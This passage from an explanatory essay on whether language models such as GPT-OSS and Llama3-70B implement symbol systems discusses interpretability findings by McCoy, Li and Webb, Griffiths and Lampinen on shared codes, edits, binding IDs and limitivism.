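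Even the networks with high flip rates didn't work like Llama3-70B. They had symbol abstraction heads, but Li and Webb found no sign that the networks used the two later kinds of head. Instead, the networks seemed to store the two items of the incomplete example in separate parts of one vector, then rotate the vector if the pattern was ABA, so that the correct item ended up where the output layer reads it. This resembles the matrix that reverses AB by swapping the letters' places without retrieving either letter. The evidence for the rotation comes from plots and probes, so it is weaker than the evidence from the edits.

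The design of the network made little difference. Li and Webb removed features of the Transformer that might favour symbolic processing, such as its use of the same weights at every position. The flip rate remained at 100% in two modified versions and was about 90% in a third. Multilayer perceptrons, which are simple networks without attention, also showed the signs of symbolic processing that Li and Webb tested for.

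Li and Webb found similar patterns in a task that required networks to link entities to their attributes. In 2024, Feng and Steinhardt had found that language models make this link with a "binding ID", a kind of tag that an entity shares with its attribute. Li and Webb report that diverse training data again encouraged this mechanism, and that a sign of it appeared in multilayer perceptrons.

### Where the structure breaks down

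Arithmetic is the clearest exception in McCoy and colleagues' own results. When fitting the formula, they withheld certain numbers from certain places. In the problems used to set the penalty, accuracy was only 0.43 when two of these unfamiliar combinations appeared, compared with 0.94 for syllogisms and 1.00, after rounding, for the other four tasks. Even without shared codes, a fit could identify the two leftover numbers and two leftover places in an arithmetic problem by elimination, and guessing how to pair them would be correct half the time.

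This failure might be due to noise or a poor choice of roles. But GPT-OSS might also encode a number differently depending on its place in the calculation. The successful edits don't rule this out, because McCoy and colleagues made them with codes fitted to a full range of combinations. For arithmetic, there is good evidence that GPT-OSS's answers depend on separable parts, but little evidence that it uses the same code for the number 3 wherever it appears.

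Language models can also treat equivalent inputs differently. Griffiths and colleagues cite cases in which capital letters, misspellings or a change of tone led models to give unsafe responses to dangerous requests, though they don't consider today's models extremely sensitive to wording in general. Symbolic systems can also fail because of small changes in input, since a single misspelling can stop an ordinary program from running.

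The influence of training statistics is harder to reconcile with exact symbols, because a rule such as "move item i to place n + 1 − i" applies equally to common and rare items. Griffiths and colleagues report that the statistics of a model's training data can interfere with systematic reasoning, and that knowledge of the world distorts how both people and language models judge whether an argument is valid. McCoy and colleagues built their problems from restricted templates, and in the GPT-OSS experiments they used only words that the model handles as single tokens. Their results therefore provide little evidence about how well the formula would fit in less regular conditions.

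In 2020, Kim and Linzen trained networks to translate sentences into representations of their meaning. If a word such as "hedgehog" had appeared only as a subject in training, the networks often made mistakes when it appeared as an object. Yet we might expect a network with one code for "hedgehog" and another for "object" to combine them easily.

McCoy and colleagues suggest that training may produce related codes only for combinations that occur in the training data. They illustrate this with word2vec, an early system that stores one vector for each word in a table. Its vector for "king" minus the vector for "man" plus the vector for "woman" is roughly the vector for "queen", although later researchers have questioned such results. If the training data had never included "queen", training would not have moved its vector to the right place, though the other words could still have systematically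 related vectors.

A reversal network could have the same problem. Its codes for all the letters that appeared in third place during training might follow one pattern, but its encoder might produce something quite different for a letter that never appeared there. McCoy and colleagues' test can't reveal this, because they withheld combinations only from the fit, and the network had already learned them. The test supports claim 3 for the states a network has learned to produce, but it leaves open whether the network has a general procedure for building such states, which is what Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted a theory to explain.

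### Approximate symbols or noisy ones?

McCoy and colleagues interpret their results as support for limitivism, the view that networks realize symbol systems only approximately. One reason is that their edits to GPT-OSS worked only about nine times in ten. The complex sentences provide more striking evidence. A decoder trained on vectors from GPT-OSS's middle layer reconstructed 71% of the sentences from the real vectors but 96% from fitted vectors, which it had never trained on.

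They attribute the difference to imprecise symbolic structure in GPT-OSS's vectors. On their account, the decoder learns to rely on this structure and makes fewer mistakes with the fitted vectors because those contain a cleaner version of it. The decoder could not have learned to use the structure if it had not been in the original vectors.

But the same numbers would arise if GPT-OSS encoded the sentence precisely and stored other information in the same vector. At the end of a sentence, a model might also need to represent the topic or what is likely to come next. This extra information could cause decoding errors, and the fitted vectors would leave it out. So the improvement from 71% to 96% doesn't show that the symbols themselves are imprecise.

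An implementationalist can also reply that every physical implementation is approximate. The voltages in a computer chip vary slightly, yet nobody concludes that the chip only approximately runs its program. This is a fair objection to using a small misfit as evidence against implementation. But chips keep restoring their voltages to standard levels, so the variations almost never affect the result. The comparison holds only if the deviations in a language model are similarly harmless.

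Some of the edits may have failed because of the researchers' choice of roles or errors in the fit, so the failures don't necessarily show that the representations aren't symbolic. Even in an exact symbol system, an edit can fail if the person making it has slightly misidentified the symbols.

Limitivism is also the view that networks approach symbol systems in some limit. McCoy and colleagues leave open whether the limit involves more training, larger networks, greater numerical precision or less noise. One could test the first two by checking whether the formula fits better as models train longer or grow larger. Li and Webb found that the flip rate rises late in training, which fits the idea, but they studied only small networks on one task.

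### Do the symbols come from the data?

Griffiths and colleagues still use symbolic systems to describe the problems that minds and networks solve, partly because modern networks show human-like abilities, such as combining familiar parts in new ways, only after training on data from symbolic systems. They include natural language, computer code and mathematics among these systems. Developers also use symbolic programs to check models' reasoning during training. Networks trained on amounts of data closer to what a child receives don't yet have strong symbolic abilities. Griffiths and colleagues leave open whether extensive experience with symbolic systems is necessary for these abilities.

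If natural language is a symbolic system, the symbolic structure inside a language model may reflect its training data as much as the demands of any one task. Li and Webb's results also suggest this, since changing the data affected the flip rate far more than changing the network's design. But people produce language, and whether their minds use symbols is part of the debate. Someone who thinks that human thought is only roughly symbolic could say the same of the text it produces, and so reject the argument's premise.

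This position does not necessarily conflict with the evidence of symbols inside GPT-OSS and Llama3-70B. Griffiths and four colleagues, including R. Thomas McCoy and Taylor Webb, allow that a better understanding of neural networks' mechanisms could show that the networks implement symbolic systems. In later work, McCoy and colleagues try to provide some of that understanding, and they conclude that symbols matter in networks' internal processing as well as in their training.

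The cognitive scientist Andrew Lampinen takes a view closer to eliminativism in his 2026 essay, *Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence*. He argues that people learn symbol manipulation with effort and use it mainly through external tools, such as written equations. With practice, people and networks internalize approximations of these tools. He notes that people may follow the systematic pattern only 70–90% of the time when researchers teach them something new.

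Lampinen's main example is mathematics. In 2024, a system from Google DeepMind reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by searching for proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check proofs. The next year, a system that reasoned in ordinary language reached gold-medal standard. A general-purpose language model has since found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a problem that had been open for almost 90 years. Lampinen accepts that such models probably wrote equations or even programs as they worked. He regards these as tools, and attributes the discoveries to the models' ability to notice patterns and promising approaches.

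The Olympiad results show that a system can do well without carrying out every step in a formal language. They don't show that dropping Lean caused the improvement, since the underlying models may also have improved in the meantime. They also don't show whether a model that reasons in ordinary language has shared codes for items and roles. Lampinen's "internalized approximations" could be the structures that McCoy and colleagues found.

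The remaining disagreement is about how much those structures explain. McCoy and colleagues give them a central role, but suggest that deviations from them may be useful, perhaps by helping a model combine strict rules with statistical knowledge. Replacing a model's vectors with fitted ones removes many of these deviations, so if they matter, the replacement should harm performance on ordinary text, where meaning depends on context and probability as well as structure. The six tasks given to GPT-OSS are a poor test of this, because a simple symbolic program could solve all six perfectly.
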